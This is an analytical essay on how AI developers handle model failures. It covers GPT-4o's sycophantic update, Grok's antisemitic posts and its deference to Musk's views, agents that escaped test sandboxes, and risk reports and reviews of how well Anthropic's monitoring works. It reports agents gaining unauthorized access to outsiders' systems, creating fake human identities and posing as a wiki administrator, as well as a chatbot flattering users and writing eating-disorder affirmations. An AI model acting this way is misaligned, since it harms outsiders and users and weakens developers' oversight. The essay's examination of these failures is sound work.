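Developers can also steer a model with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that it receives before each conversation. A system prompt is quick to change, but it does not fully determine what the model does.

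### GPT-4o and flattery

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It also reinforced users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, and it wrote them.

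OpenAI had some warning. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said this version felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically flag sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts but launched it, which it later called "the wrong call".

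People often enjoy flattery, so the favorable user data were weak evidence that the model did not flatter them too much. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal in training, so the training had much the same weakness as the user trial.

OpenAI therefore knew about the general hazard and had a vague warning about this version, but it probably did not know how the update would behave. The Army had a clearer warning about Patriot, because its testers had identified the specific mistake that later killed two airmen. OpenAI mentions no deadline or competitor in its account. The pressure it describes came from favorable user data, and a company that wants people to keep using its product has an obvious commercial reason to give that data weight.

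OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. It watched the update for two days, changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches if a model behaved badly, even when user data looked good. This response is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect from companies that sell error-prone AI. Users bore whatever harm the bad advice did in the meantime, and OpenAI gave no estimate of that harm.

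### Grok's old instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers people publicly on his social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update on the night of July 7 had unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

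Knight Capital's failure also began when a software change revived something obsolete, and both Knight and xAI had recently had a warning. xAI's warning came in May 2025, when Grok repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review to change the chatbot, and promised new safeguards, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

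The two failures had different causes, so a better code review might not have prevented the second. But after May, xAI knew that a small change to Grok's instructions could quickly affect what it posted in public. The company could have tested each update on a few hundred typical posts before release. Microsoft had a similar failure in 2016, when it took down its chatbot Tay after users got it to praise Hitler within a day of its release, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

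xAI's reasons for going ahead are less clear. Musk had announced on July 4 that Grok was significantly better, and the launch of a new model, Grok 4, was days away. That timing suggests a rush but does not prove one. Musk was also trying to adjust Grok's politics. In a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both left-wing answers and "mechahitler". He had spent several hours trying to fix this with the system prompt but thought the problem lay in the underlying model.

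When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a topic, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model was trying to align itself with the company. xAI then added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from independent analysis.

xAI removed the outdated instructions, apologized and published the new system prompt, so it did respond to the embarrassment. But the people whom Grok insulted included many who had never chosen to use it, and xAI had two serious failures of the same product within about two months.

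### Agents that reached outsiders' systems

AI agents can also run commands and use websites, so they can do damage directly, while chatbots do harm mostly through what people read. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents got out of the restricted environments meant to contain them and took unauthorized actions online. He objects to the word "rogue" because it treats the agents as if they were people and hides other important issues.

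The best-documented incident involved Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute gave it a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations. That is 21% of runs, but with so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Moody adds that agents in these tests created fake human identities to try to trick people.

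Anthropic had similar trouble in tests built by a partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and in July 2026 disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

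The wider search was substantial, and Anthropic notified everyone affected. But control includes noticing incidents, and the company took about seven months to notice the one in January. The search's last stage relied on Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, so it could have missed anything Claude is bad at recognizing.

OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. They made some edits through an account whose name looked almost identical to the administrator's. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

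These were failures in testing and training, and the testers had deliberately turned off safeguards that released products have. Turning them off is reasonable, because leaving them on could hide what the model can do, but it also makes an accidental connection to the internet much more dangerous.

The harm fell on outsiders, as it had with Grok, so the developers had less selfish reason to prevent it than if it had harmed their own systems. Their first explanations were not always reliable. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, whose job includes scrutinizing AI companies, criticized Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked the letter back.

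However, Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic each reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training environment. This is good evidence for the weak version of the self-interest claim, because the companies gave up time in a close race after fairly limited damage.

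### What developers know about their own models

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its models as of July 15. One section covers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

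The argument covers eight ways such harm could happen, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, says the most important premise is that current models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehavior from Anthropic's monitoring. If that is true, the lack of observed sabotage is evidence that the models are not trying it.

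When monitoring finds no serious flaw in a model, how reassuring that is depends on how good the monitoring is. If the chance of a serious hidden flaw was 10% beforehand, and the monitoring would catch such a flaw 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If the monitoring would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 7%.

METR, an independent organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing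 examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but allowed it and removed nothing, which counts in the company's favor. Still, if a model is safe mostly because it is not capable enough to do serious harm, its developer needs to know how capable the next model will be.

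METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and based this conclusion on the general trend and some extra information from Anthropic. Anthropic lists the possibility of a sudden change in abilities or behavior among the main limitations of its argument.

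A clean record is weak evidence too. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) cited weeks of public use without a major incident as one reason for confidence in the model Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model had broken into an outsider's system during a test in January, but nobody discovered this until August. METR's statement about public use could still be true, since the break-in happened in testing, but the reviewers lacked evidence directly relevant to their question.

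Anthropic also disclosed lapses in its own precautions. A gap in one of its filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons went unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another case, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. The company deserves credit for reporting these problems, but its serious interest in safety evidently did not prevent them.

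Competition also limits what outsiders can check. In November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. That is a legitimate business reason, but the public has to take much of the conclusion on trust.

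### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic also withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could use the model to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

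Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the delay among the company's costly safety decisions. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost the company a lot but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. For instance, people might have blamed Anthropic for a wave of hacking, which would be a selfish reason for restraint. The delay supports the self-interest claim either way, because the claim does not require noble motives.

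The restriction was short. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months of preparation may have been enough to make those safeguards work. But the restriction mainly addressed what customers might do with the model, so it provides less evidence about whether Anthropic could predict what the model would do on its own. The British institute published its findings about Mythos 5 in August, after Fable 5 had gone on sale.

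### Agreed limits and the fear of falling behind

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control of the future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

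OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies are not left behind, and it described its September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost". This is close to the prisoner's dilemma. If self-interest were enough, OpenAI would not need an agreement, because each developer would stop at the point where it could no longer keep control. OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, also praises commercial competition for driving progress and giving people a choice, so the company is not asking developers to stop competing.

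As a leading company, OpenAI may have wanted limits partly to restrain its rivals, but it had already paused once without an agreement. The proposal's bigger weakness is that it does not specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity measures ability and would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery. But OpenAI also says that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the real problem.

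Calvin also criticized Anthropic for dropping from its safety policy a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility and argues that a company has more influence on the industry's safety standards when its models are among the best. He could be right, but this argument gives even a safety-minded company a reason to keep up with its rivals.

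### Errors that cannot be undone

The responses to the GPT-4o and Grok failures moderately support the self-interest claim. Both companies noticed within days, fixed the immediate problem and changed how they worked. Releasing a product and correcting it later can be sensible when mistakes cost little. If more testing would cost $10 million, and a flaw would cost the company $1 million a day and take four days to fix, releasing first is cheaper even if the flaw is certain.

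If the flaw could do $5 billion of damage before anyone could respond, the same tests would pay for themselves by removing just a 0.2% chance of that damage, assuming the company would have to pay for it. A company used to fixing flaws after release might not notice that its products can now do this much damage before it can respond.

Developers do try to treat severe risks differently from problems they can discover through use. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would learn about subtle problems from real use, but that it tests extensively for known severe risks before launch. Waymo also made this distinction, expanding gradually with a technology that could kill people. But AI developers may not follow their stricter rules reliably. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filter was in one of the areas where the company had most reason to be careful.

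A mistaken military strike cannot be undone. On February 28, 2026, at the start of the U.S.-Israeli war with Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The U.S. military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Planners may have reviewed many of the targets long before, so the pace alone does not show that people checked them carelessly.

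Nobody has publicly established whether Maven contributed to the Minab strike. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing U.S. officials, that blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both accounts could be right, since software can work as designed and still pass on an outdated target.

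Maven reportedly also used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. A builder that cannot find out how the deployer used its component cannot learn much from the result. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so it remains unknown what warnings the military had and who received them.
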